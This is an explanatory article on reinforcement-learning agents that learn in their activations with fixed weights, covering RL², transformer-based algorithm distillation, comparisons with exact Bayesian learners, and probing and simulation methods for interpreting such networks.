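# Reinforcement-learning agents that learn in their activations: what their weights and activations reveal

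## How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current systems a neural network computes that rule. The network's weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between its units, and training adjusts them. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, and they change from one input to the next.

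Ordinarily, everything an agent learns ends up in its weights. As the agent acts, a training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. This is slow. The best Atari-playing agents of the mid-2010s needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, which *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) estimates as nearly 40 days of non-stop play. The human player in the same comparison had practised for two hours.

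Meta-reinforcement learning tries to narrow that gap by training one agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Some meta-learners still change their weights on a new task, but start from better initial weights. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call these gradient-based and distinguish them from memory-based learners, whose weights can stay fixed. A memory-based agent takes in its history of states, actions and rewards on the new task, and this history changes its activations in ways that lead to better actions. This is now called in-context reinforcement learning. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to two papers from 2016. The usual explanation, which they label a hypothesis, is that the trained network carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its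 forward pass, the computation from input to output. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, require that the history carry evidence about the task and that the agent's later decisions change accordingly, which is a stricter test than whether the agent merely reacts to its history.

### The RL² set-up

The two papers appeared in the same month. Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI named their method RL². Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). The designs are so similar that *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) uses the name RL² for both.

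The agent is a recurrent network, so some of its activations, called the hidden state, carry over from one time step to the next. An ordinary policy receives only the current state of the environment. Duan and colleagues' network also receives its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode, so its hidden state can record what worked.

An episode is one attempt at a task, and a trial is a run of episodes on the same task. When an episode ends, the environment starts again but the hidden state carries over. When the trial ends, a new task comes along and the hidden state returns to its starting value. (Wang and colleagues write "episode" where Duan and colleagues write "trial", which is a trap for anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

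Training maximises the total discounted reward over the whole trial, so exploration is worthwhile whenever it gains more reward later than it loses early. If the objective covered one episode at a time, training would discourage spending the first episode exploring. The task changes from trial to trial without any signal, so a single fixed way of acting does poorly, and the network has to infer the current task from its own actions and rewards.

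The agent therefore learns at two speeds. The outer loop is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the weights over many thousands of trials. The inner loop is the adaptation within one trial, during which the weights stay fixed. Each reward enters the network and changes the hidden state, from which the network produces the next action. The name *RL²* refers to this nesting, in which one reinforcement-learning algorithm learns another. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if the outer loop reaches its optimum, the inner loop mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best possible use of the evidence given how common each task is. Alver and Precup propose that the hidden state then works as a belief state, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be facing.

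### What the agents of 2016 could do

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know the probabilities at the start, so it has to try the arms to find a good one. It has a limited number of pulls, and each pull of a poor arm lowers the total reward it can expect.

Duan and colleagues trained RL² networks on bandits whose arms had reward probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms on 1,000 instances per setting. Thompson sampling draws a guess at each arm's probability from the current posterior and plays the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The Gittins index scores each arm separately and is Bayes-optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards.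 The table gives the average total reward.

| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 arms and 100 pulls, a policy that ignored its rewards would average 50, because the arms are indistinguishable without reward information. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would average about 83. The network's score of 78.7 is therefore evidence that it learns within the trial. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scores well below the Gittins index. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's score, so the architecture can implement a better inner loop than the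 one the outer loop produced.

In small mazes, where a trial consisted of two episodes with the same layout and target, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again, and when it ran for three more episodes, the average rose back to about 43 or 44 steps.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then explicitly froze its weights by setting the training algorithm's learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. The agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB but more than the Gittins index. This result averages the best 5 of 100 training configurations, which the researchers picked on one half of the test bandits and scored on the other half. It therefore shows how well the method can perform, but rather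 little about how reliably it does so. Their control is more persuasive, because the agent performed at chance when they withheld the reward input.

Another bandit from Wang and colleagues, with eleven arms and five pulls, shows the effect of rewarding the whole trial. One arm gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, an amount that encodes which arm gives 5. A first pull on one of the other ten arms yields 1.4 on average, while the eleventh yields only 0.55. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the arm that gives 5 on every remaining pull. Such tuning to the training tasks also has a drawback. Agents trained on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always summed to one did worse when tested on arms with independent probabilities.

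In a further experiment the payout probabilities drifted during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and only the rewards gave away which sort of trial it was. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a textbook model of learning, to the agent's choices. The rule moves an estimate a certain fraction of the way towards each new outcome, and that fraction is the learning rate. The fitted learning rate came out higher in the fast-changing trials, although the weights were the same throughout. (The fit improved further with a term for occasional lapses, so the agent's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.)

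The "two-step task", which Wang and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience, suggests that an agent's choices are not always enough to identify the algorithm behind them. Each of two first actions leads to its own second state with probability 0.75, and otherwise to the other one. One second state gives a reward nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. If a reward follows a rare transition, a learner that only repeats rewarded actions will repeat its first action, whereas a learner that plans with a model of the transitions will switch, since the other action is more likely to lead back to the rewarded state. The trained agent switched. Neuroscientists conventionally read that pattern as a sign of planning, although the algorithm that trained this agent uses no model. Wang and colleagues warn that a learner without a model can make the same choices if it represents the states in a suitable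 way, and they suspect that their network does so.

### The same thing with attention

A standard transformer stores past states, actions and rewards as a sequence of entries, called its context, and uses this sequence at every step instead of updating a hidden state. Fixed weight matrices turn each entry into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current step, the network takes the inner product of the current query with the key of each entry up to that point, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those numbers. For the whole sequence, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values and D is the dimension of the vectors.

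Attention weights, the softmax numbers in a transformer, are activations despite their name, because the network computes them anew from each context. In *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, Melo (2022) argues that they behave like parameters that depend on context, and that a weighted sum over past transitions can represent the current task and change as experience comes in. His agent, TrMRL, keeps the RL² scheme but replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) objects that TrMRL's memory works mainly within an episode. Learning over a trial requires context from earlier episodes as well.

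Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, build that requirement into the training data. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the early, poor episodes to the late, competent ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far, using stretches long enough to span several episodes. Because the actions in each history keep improving, accurate prediction requires a policy slightly better than the one shown in the context. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context, and its performance improves as its own actions and rewards fill that context. The weights stay fixed during this inner loop, as in RL², but the outer loop is imitation, unlike in RL².

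Laskin and colleagues compared RL² with the distilled transformer on a ten-armed bandit. The odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered arms were at test. Both agents learned in context on bandits like those in training, but the transformer coped better with the reversal. A transformer trained only on expert play, with no learning progress in its data, did poorly in both conditions. RL² generally did no better with a transformer than with a recurrent network, so architecture alone does not explain the difference. Son, Lee and Kim point out in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) that a transformer imitating a learning algorithm also copies its faults. The source algorithms update their policies gradually, and the transformers inherit the resulting poor behaviour.

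### A one-unit agent

A toy case small enough to check by hand shows how weights and activations divide the work. Take a two-armed bandit and a network with a single recurrent unit, h, which starts each trial at 0 and after every pull follows

h ← 0.9h + 0.1u

where u is +1 for a rewarded left pull, −1 for a rewarded right pull and 0 for a pull that pays nothing. The agent goes left if h is positive and right if h is negative, and it tosses a coin at exactly 0. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and they never change.

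Suppose the coin flip selects left and three left pulls in a row are rewarded. Then h rises to 0.1, then to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and then to 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.271. In another trial the coin flip selects right, three right pulls are rewarded, and h ends at −0.271. The agent prefers left in the first trial and right in the second, with the same weights in both.

The update rule in those weights is equivalent to h ← h + 0.1(u − h), which is Rescorla–Wagner with a learning rate of 0.1. Together with the rule for choosing an arm, the weights also reveal a flaw. An unrewarded pull shrinks h but cannot change its sign, so the agent never leaves the first arm that gives a reward, however badly that arm does afterwards. The weights do not show which arm that was in the current trial.

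Unlike the weights, the activation shows the agent's current preference but not its learning rule. A value of 0.271 means that the agent prefers left, and shows how strongly. But a unit that just added 0.0903 for every rewarded left pull would also reach 0.271 after three such pulls, though after a fourth it would be at 0.361 rather than 0.344. Different histories can also leave nearly the same value. Three rewarded left pulls followed by nine blanks leave h at 0.105, almost what a single rewarded pull leaves.

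More data can close either gap. Anyone with the weights and a full record of the pulls can compute h. Anyone with a series of h values and the matching pulls can recover the rule, since the steps of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 shrink by a tenth each time. Real networks divide information between weights and activations less cleanly than this toy agent, which keeps its learning rate in its weights. In Wang and colleagues' drifting bandit tasks, the effective learning rate depended on the activations and changed while the weights stayed fixed.

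An attention-based agent could make the same choices without storing h. It would instead keep the past u values and average them, giving each pull a tenth less attention than the pull after it. After three rewarded pulls, the attention weights would be about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, from the latest to the earliest. The choices match because the average always has the same sign as h.

### Ways of looking inside

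Weight-based analysis explains a network from its fixed parameters, with little or no input data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation. "Mechanistic interpretability" originally meant this kind of analysis. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term to a series of posts that began in 2020 and set out to explain neurons by their weights, before its meaning widened to almost any inspection of a network's internals. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes one weight-based technique, which multiplies the weight matrices of attention heads in different layers to show how the heads combine, without running the model.

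Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that a network's weights can reveal the rule it follows. They took up a public challenge to find the hidden rule by which an image classifier labelled handwritten digits. Decomposing the weights of their own version of the classifier revealed the rule in one dominant component, which measured how closely the input matched a particular image or its negative. They needed no training data or hints, but their method requires a special kind of layer, without the usual nonlinearity, and does not work on the challenge's original network. Single weights in ordinary dense networks are seldom interpretable, because many features share the same weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds short explanations for a large share of the weights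 in transformers whose weights are mostly zero, but has no such success with dense ones. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the parameters into directions that each carry out one mechanism, so far only in toy models.

Activation-based analysis explains a network using the values its units have when it receives particular inputs. This requires running the network, and the findings cover the situations in which it was run. According to Pearce and colleagues, this approach dominates current research.

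A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For the toy agent, it might predict the better arm from h. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list this as a problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, noting that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

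Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting them one at a time is unreliable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each pattern of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item represents one recognisable feature. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. Pearce and colleagues object that such dictionaries show which features are present, but not how the network forms them or how they affect later computation.

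An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or attention, made to test whether they cause the behaviour. Changing the toy agent's h from 0.271 to −0.271 makes the agent go right on the next pull, which shows that h drives the choice. This doesn't reveal the update rule, but a researcher can then study the rule by letting the agent continue and watching how h changes from its new value.

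*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for good solutions according to some internal objective. Researchers dispute what should count as one. Inspecting an agent's weights before deployment might miss what it learns afterwards, because the weights determine how experience will change the agent, but what it learns from that experience is stored in activations that do not yet exist.

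## Bandit agents compared with an exact Bayesian learner

For a few simple tasks, researchers can specify the best possible learner exactly, including everything it has to remember. They can then give that learner and a trained network the same experience and compare them step by step. Analyses of activations usually lack such a standard because nobody knows in advance what the hidden state should contain.

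### Why training on many tasks favours Bayesian learning

Suppose an outer loop trains a network to predict coin flips. Each trial uses a new coin, whose bias θ comes from a fixed distribution p(θ), and the network gives a probability for heads before every flip. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. The network never receives θ, so the sequences it sees follow a mixture over all the coins:

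ξ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) dθ

The average loss of any predictor ρ exceeds the lowest possible average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ρ from ξ. This divergence is zero only when their probabilities agree, so the best predictor is ξ itself. Its probability for the next flip is the average of θ under the posterior, which is p(θ) updated by Bayes' rule on the flips so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the mix of training tasks supplies the prior and correct updating lowers the loss.

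Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) develop this argument in general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Training on sampled tasks approximates an average over the whole task distribution. For an agent that acts, the policy that maximises this average using only its own history is the Bayes-optimal one. A real network may not reach this optimum. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), it can do so only if some setting of its weights can represent the Bayes-optimal solution and training finds that setting.

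### What the Bayesian learner has to remember

Suppose one arm of a win-or-nothing bandit pays out with probability θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This flat prior is called Beta(1,1). A win adds one to the first number, a loss adds one to the second, and the expected payoff is the first number divided by the sum of both. Two wins and a loss, in any order, lead to Beta(3,2) and an expected payoff of 3/5. The expected payoff goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5 if the loss comes last, and from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 if it comes first.

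The two counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses nothing needed for the best prediction or action. They also compress the past, since the more than one million possible sequences of 20 results produce only 21 different pairs of counts. Remembering only the expected payoff would not be enough. An arm with one win and one loss has an expected payoff of 1/2, as does an arm with ten of each, but another win raises the first to 3/5 and the second only to 12/23, or about 0.52.

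With two arms, the belief state consists of one such distribution per arm, and four counts describe it in full. The Bayes-optimal agent picks the arm with the highest value of

Q(a) = Σᵣ p(r | counts of a) · [r + γ · max Q after adding r to the counts of a]

where the sum runs over possible rewards, γ discounts later rewards, and Q is zero once the trial is over. The second term in the brackets makes exploration worthwhile, since a result that changes the counts can improve later choices. Computing this recursion directly takes too long, so researchers use the Gittins index instead, although it may be slightly off over a short trial.

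### Fourteen tasks with a known answer

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Ten are pure prediction tasks, with coin flips, three-way categories, or numbers drawn from exponential or Gaussian distributions. The other four are two-armed bandits, two with win-or-nothing rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. Every trial lasts 20 steps.

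The researchers trained ten networks per task, each starting from different random weights. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry two vectors from step to step, a hidden state and a cell state. Each vector had 32 numbers in the prediction networks and 256 in the bandit agents, for a total memory of 64 or 512 numbers. The researchers trained the prediction networks on the logarithmic loss for 10 million steps and the bandit agents by reinforcement learning for 100 million.

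Mikulik and colleagues compared behaviour on the prediction tasks by summing the KL divergences between the trained network's predictions and the Bayesian learner's over a trial. On the bandit tasks they compared total reward, because several policies can be equally good. The two were almost indistinguishable by both measures. In the example trials they kept matching up to 30 steps, although the training trials lasted only 20. The ten training runs differed early on but later converged on the same Bayes-optimal behaviour.

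So both conditions for Bayes-optimality seem to hold in these small tasks. To test what happens when a network cannot represent the optimal solution, the researchers also trained networks without recurrence that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the whole trial restored performance almost completely on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off as the window grew.

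### The simulation test

Even if the network behaves like the Bayesian learner, it may not remember the same things, as the two-step task showed. Mikulik and colleagues therefore borrowed a test from theoretical computer science that compares agents as state machines. A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine because it computes an output and a new state from the current input and the previous state. The Bayesian learner is also a state machine, with its counts as the state.

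Machine M simulates machine N if a map φ from N's states to M's states meets two requirements. When both machines receive the same inputs, φ must turn every sequence of states in N into a sequence that M could itself go through. And M in state φ(s) must give the same output as N in state s. If each machine simulates the other, they count as computationally equivalent. Exact simulation is too strict for networks with continuous states, so the researchers measured how nearly it holds:

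1. They gave both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms, and the Bayesian learner received the same pulls and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's 64 or 512 numbers to a few principal components, the directions in which its states vary most. They kept as many components as the Bayesian learner has numbers to track, between two and four.
3. They trained a separate small network to serve as φ, using 500 trials, and evaluated it on 500 others.
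4. They measured state dissimilarity, the mean squared error between the mapped states and the receiving agent's actual states.
5. They measured output dissimilarity by placing each mapped state in the receiving agent and comparing its output with that of the original agent. When the recurrent network was the receiver, φ set the first few components and all the rest took their average values.

They did this in both directions. The appendix reports how much of the variance in the network's state the retained components explain:

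| Tasks | What the Bayesian learner tracks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (3) | Heads and tails | 0.98 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Three-way categories (3) | A count per category | 0.93–0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Exponential numbers (2) | How many numbers, and their sum | 0.95–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Gaussian numbers (2) | Estimated mean and its precision | 0.95–0.97 | 0.88–0.94 |
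| Win-or-nothing bandits (2) | Wins and losses for each arm | 0.97–0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Gaussian bandits (2) | Mean and precision for each arm | 0.94–0.95 | 0.90–0.92 |

A few components capture nearly all the variance in these states. This is not evidence of learning, because in ten of the fourteen tasks a few components explained more of the variance before training than after.

When φ mapped the trained network's states to Bayesian ones, both dissimilarities were almost negligible. When set to a mapped state, the Bayesian learner gave nearly the same output as the network. The reverse worked less well. When the researchers put mapped Bayesian states into the network, its output sometimes differed noticeably from the Bayesian learner's.

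Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network distinguishes histories that the Bayesian learner treats as the same. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but they may leave an LSTM in two different states. φ can assign only one network state to each pair of counts, so it could not reproduce both. In the earlier toy agent, a rewarded left pull followed by an unrewarded one leaves the single unit h at 0.09, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.1, although the left arm has one win and one loss in both cases.

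The training objective does not penalise such surplus distinctions as long as they do not harm the output, so the network's memory can be a sufficient statistic without being a minimal one. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not confirm it with a separate test. Their method may also have contributed to the asymmetry, because setting dozens or hundreds of components to their averages might put the network into states it never reaches by itself.

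### Why untrained networks pass part of the test

On the bandits, state dissimilarity was often about as low for a network with random weights as for a fully trained one. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large untrained recurrent network is very likely to turn each input history into a distinct sequence of hidden states. These states therefore record the entire history, including the counts.

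A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose that at every pull the unit halves its value and then adds 1 for a win. Starting from 0, two wins and a loss leave it at 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5, depending on when the loss came. All eight possible histories of three pulls lead to different values. A flexible decoder can therefore do the counting itself, by learning that 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 all mean "two wins, one loss", even though the unit never counted anything.

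Measuring outputs as well as states guards against this mistake, since a random network that records everything still acts at random. Mikulik and colleagues therefore require both dissimilarities to be low in both directions. An ordinary decoding study measures only the equivalent of state dissimilarity, and only in one direction, from the network to the quantity of interest. A good score may reflect information that was present before training, so it needs to be compared with the score from an untrained copy of the network. As with any probe, testing whether the agent uses the information requires an intervention.

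### Probes with controls

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applies such controls to agents that resemble RL² agents but differ from them. Each agent trains on a single task, and what it has seen fully determines the hidden quantity, so a belief state would have no uncertainty to represent. The advantage is that the correct answer for the probe is known at every step.

Each task involves a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads symbols. At each step the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees all the symbols but not the automaton's state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and even is the accepting state. Allchin computes the best achievable success rate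 by working backwards from the last step, and expresses every agent's reward as a fraction of that rate. Random play scores 0.67 on parity.

The main agents use a recurrent network called a GRU, with 128 hidden units. Allchin first trained the same architecture by supervised learning to name the automaton's state. It reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The architecture can therefore represent the state, so if a reward-trained GRU fails the probe, the failure comes from what it learned.

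Allchin's basic measurement uses an on-policy probe, which is a linear probe trained on the agent's own play. Raw accuracy would be misleading, because if the automaton spends 70% of its time in one state, a probe that always predicts that state is right 70% of the time. Allchin therefore reports recovery, the probe's improvement over this baseline as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. In this example, an accuracy of 85% would be a recovery of 0.5.

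Even this correction leaves a bias, because an agent's play influences which states the automaton visits, and a narrow selection can make them easier to tell apart. The off-policy probe removes that influence by feeding random play to the frozen network. Across 153 new automata with five training runs each, average recovery was below 0.5 for 106 automata with the on-policy probe and for 112 with the off-policy probe. Ten of the 112 had passed the on-policy probe only because of the agents' narrow play. On a task that requires a running remainder modulo 5, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. With a more flexible, nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 original failures still failed.

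The reservoir effect suggests that the history should always be present, so these failures probably occurred because the information was hard to extract. Whether a quantity can be decoded depends on the decoder as well as the network. The number of wins in 20 pulls changes gradually, and Mikulik and colleagues used a decoder with three hidden layers. By contrast, parity flips with every 1, and Allchin's probes had to track it over as many as 64 symbols with at most one hidden layer.

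Agents failed on 86 of the 103 automata in which no symbol merges two states, but on only 20 of the 50 in which some symbol does. On parity, every 1 affects the final answer, so the agent has to track whether the number of 1s is even or odd throughout. Allchin suggests that the reward does little to help the agent learn this, because a single random symbol later on makes even and odd equally likely. An early choice then has no effect on the reward unless the agent has already learned to react to such symbols.

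In the interventional probe, Allchin changes the activations along the direction that the linear probe associates with another state, and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one the automaton's rule predicts. The control is a change of equal size in a random direction. In seven agents given extra training to predict the true state, the preferred action changed as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random directions.

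Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results in a task where the sequence has to end with 101. The probe read the automaton's state well, although the agents' control was far from optimal. The predicted change occurred in 4–47% of cases across five training runs, against 4–7% for random directions, and two of the runs did no better than random. In those two, the state was decodable, but there is no sign that it guided the action along the direction tested. Allchin points out that the network might still use the state in some other form.

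A preliminary extension to language models shows that probe scores need a baseline from before training. On a remainder task modulo 7, a probe read the state from an untuned Qwen2.5 model with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is about 0.14. A high score after training would therefore be weak evidence of what the training had added. In one run that later collapsed, the probe still scored 0.78 although the agent earned only 0.06 of the best possible reward, less than random play would earn.

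### Training an agent to predict

A different training signal might make the network discard surplus distinctions if reward alone doesn't. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents with nearly the same architecture. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, from which the rest of the network chooses actions. In the RL² agent, reward trains every part. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions.

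The predictive agent's bottleneck describes a probability distribution over hidden situations. Training slightly penalizes changes from the previous step's distribution, so that beliefs change only as far as new evidence requires. Because Kuo and colleagues built some of the structure of Bayesian updating into the agent, its success cannot show that reward-trained agents develop the same structure by themselves.

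They chose six kinds of task in which the exact belief state is computable:

| Task | Bayesian belief state | Steps | Which agent approached the best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Pulls and wins for each arm | 40 | Both |
| Bandit whose arms switch between two payoff levels | Probability of each arm's current level | 300 | Both |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | Probability that it is on the left | 20–30 | Both |
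| Tiger that sometimes changes doors | Probability that it is on the left | 30–40 | Both when hints are 80% accurate, only the predictive agent at 70% |
| Eleven arms, one of which identifies the best | Probability that each of the other ten is best | 6 | Only the predictive agent |
| Cart with a hidden goal | Probability that the goal is on the right | 30 | Both |

The tiger tasks show how a belief state can be more than a set of counts. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other door gives +10, and listening gives −1 and a hint about the tiger's position. If hints are 80% accurate, one hint of "left" raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8. Opening the right-hand door would then give an average reward of −12. A second hint of "left" raises the probability to 0.94 and the average reward for opening the right-hand door to about 3.5.

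If the tiger stays put, the order of the hints is irrelevant, and "left" and "right" cancel out. If it changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step, older hints count for less. "Left" followed by "right" then gives a probability of 0.42 that the tiger is on the left, and the reverse order gives 0.58. A network that keeps these two histories apart is right to do so here, whereas with a stationary tiger the distinction would be surplus. (The appendix gives 0.1 as the chance of a move, although one figure caption gives 0.9.)

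Kuo and colleagues applied the simulation test to both layers of both agents, over at least five training runs. On the standard bandit, they found the same asymmetry as Mikulik and colleagues: the RL² agent's return was close to optimal, but its recurrent layer did not match the Bayesian belief states. The predictive agent's bottleneck matched them most closely. The RL² agent's bottleneck was the same size but matched less closely, so a narrow layer is not enough by itself. The predictive agent's recurrent layer also remained far from the Bayesian states, so the close match appeared only at its bottleneck, where the researchers had designed the agent to express a belief.

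On the eleven-armed bandit, the RL² agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently. Wang and colleagues' agent had solved a similar task in 2016. According to Kuo and colleagues, the earlier agent received the information in a structured code, while theirs had to infer it from the size of the reward. The RL² failure is therefore specific to this version of the task and this training set-up.

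The agent whose beliefs were closer to the exact Bayesian learner's also generalised better. The researchers trained both agents on the moving tiger task with hints that were 70% accurate, then tested them without further training on hints that were 80% accurate. The predictive agent scored −15.94 ± 3.82 and the RL² agent −25.56 ± 1.80. In another test, the researchers trained both agents on eleven-armed bandits whose best arm was always among the first five, then moved the best arm to the other five. The predictive agent learned faster after the change. Because the two agents differed in their whole training signal, these comparisons cannot show that the belief representation caused the better results.

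Kuo and colleagues also removed the predictive agent's penalty on changing beliefs. Its match with the Bayesian learner worsened on most tasks, so prediction alone does not explain the whole result. The largest effect was on the eleven-armed bandit, where output dissimilarity rose by 0.56 ± 0.08 with Bayesian states fed into the network. On the switching bandits, the match improved very slightly. Letting the reward signal train the recurrent layer as well brought no clear gain.

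### The rule in the weights

All these studies examined their networks' states and outputs, but none examined the weights, which hold the prior and update rule a Bayesian learner needs before a trial begins. In one of Mikulik and colleagues' coin tasks, for example, the prior is Beta(1,5), so most coins favour tails. A Bayes-optimal network trained on this task should give heads a probability of 1/6 before the first flip and 2/7 after one head, while one trained on a flat prior should give 1/2 and then 2/3. The difference must come from the weights, since neither network has seen the current coin at the start. The researchers could confirm this difference from the predictions, but they did not trace which weights encode the prior or how those weights update the network's state after a flip.

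The ten networks per task also started from different random weights, and the simulation test does not show whether they learned the same mechanism. One network might update something like a pair of counts, while another might store the sequence and add it up only when it produces an output. Both could match the Bayesian learner on the sampled trials and still differ on a history outside the sample. Mikulik and colleagues consider sampling enough possible experiences the main difficulty in applying their test to more complex agents. Studies of fixed points and Jacobians give more direct evidence about the update rule, because they examine how a small change in the hidden state grows or fades from one step to the next.

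## Learning a new task or recognising a known one

When an agent improves over a trial with its weights fixed, the weights may encode a learning algorithm that uses rewards to work out how to act in a task the agent has never encountered. Alternatively, they may already encode a policy for each familiar task, so that the agent only has to identify which one it faces.

An agent that learns each task afresh and one that recognises tasks it was trained on can behave the same on familiar tasks and differently on others. Suppose the training tasks are two bandits, one whose left arm pays out 90% of the time and whose right arm pays out 10% of the time, and its mirror image. An agent that recognises tasks needs to track only the odds that it faces the first bandit. A win on the left multiplies these odds by 9, and a loss divides them by 9. If the agent then faces a bandit whose left arm pays out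 60% of the time and whose right arm pays out 80%, pulling the left arm still raises the odds more often than it lowers them, so the agent can settle on the worse arm for good. An agent that estimated each arm's payoff separately could find the better one, provided it kept trying both.

The difference between learning a new task and recognising a known one shrinks as the training tasks become more varied. If training includes every pair of payoffs for a two-armed bandit, recognising a bandit means estimating its two payoffs, and an exact Bayesian learner can be described as doing either. It is then more useful to ask how much the weights store about particular tasks and how much the agent has to learn from its own experience.

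### Revealing the task to the agent

Alver and Precup favour recognition. They treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment's state, so the belief state they expect to find in the network gives each task i a probability b(i). At every step, Bayes' rule updates it:

b(i) ← η · b(i) · p(new observation and reward | task i, last observation and action)

where η makes the probabilities sum to one. To test this, they trained a control agent that they call RL¹. They reset its hidden state between episodes, and from the second episode onwards they added the identity of the task to its observations. RL¹ cannot carry anything from one episode to the next, so it has no means of learning across episodes. If it nevertheless performs like RL², they argue, then what RL² carries across must be a belief about the task's identity.

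The first environment is a bandit with two possible tasks. One arm always pays 1 and the other never pays, and a trial has ten episodes of one pull each. Both agents learned to pick an arm at random and then stay with the paying arm, earning an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. The second environment is a corridor with the goal at either the left or the right end, and a trial has two episodes. Both agents searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average. The results cover 20 training runs.

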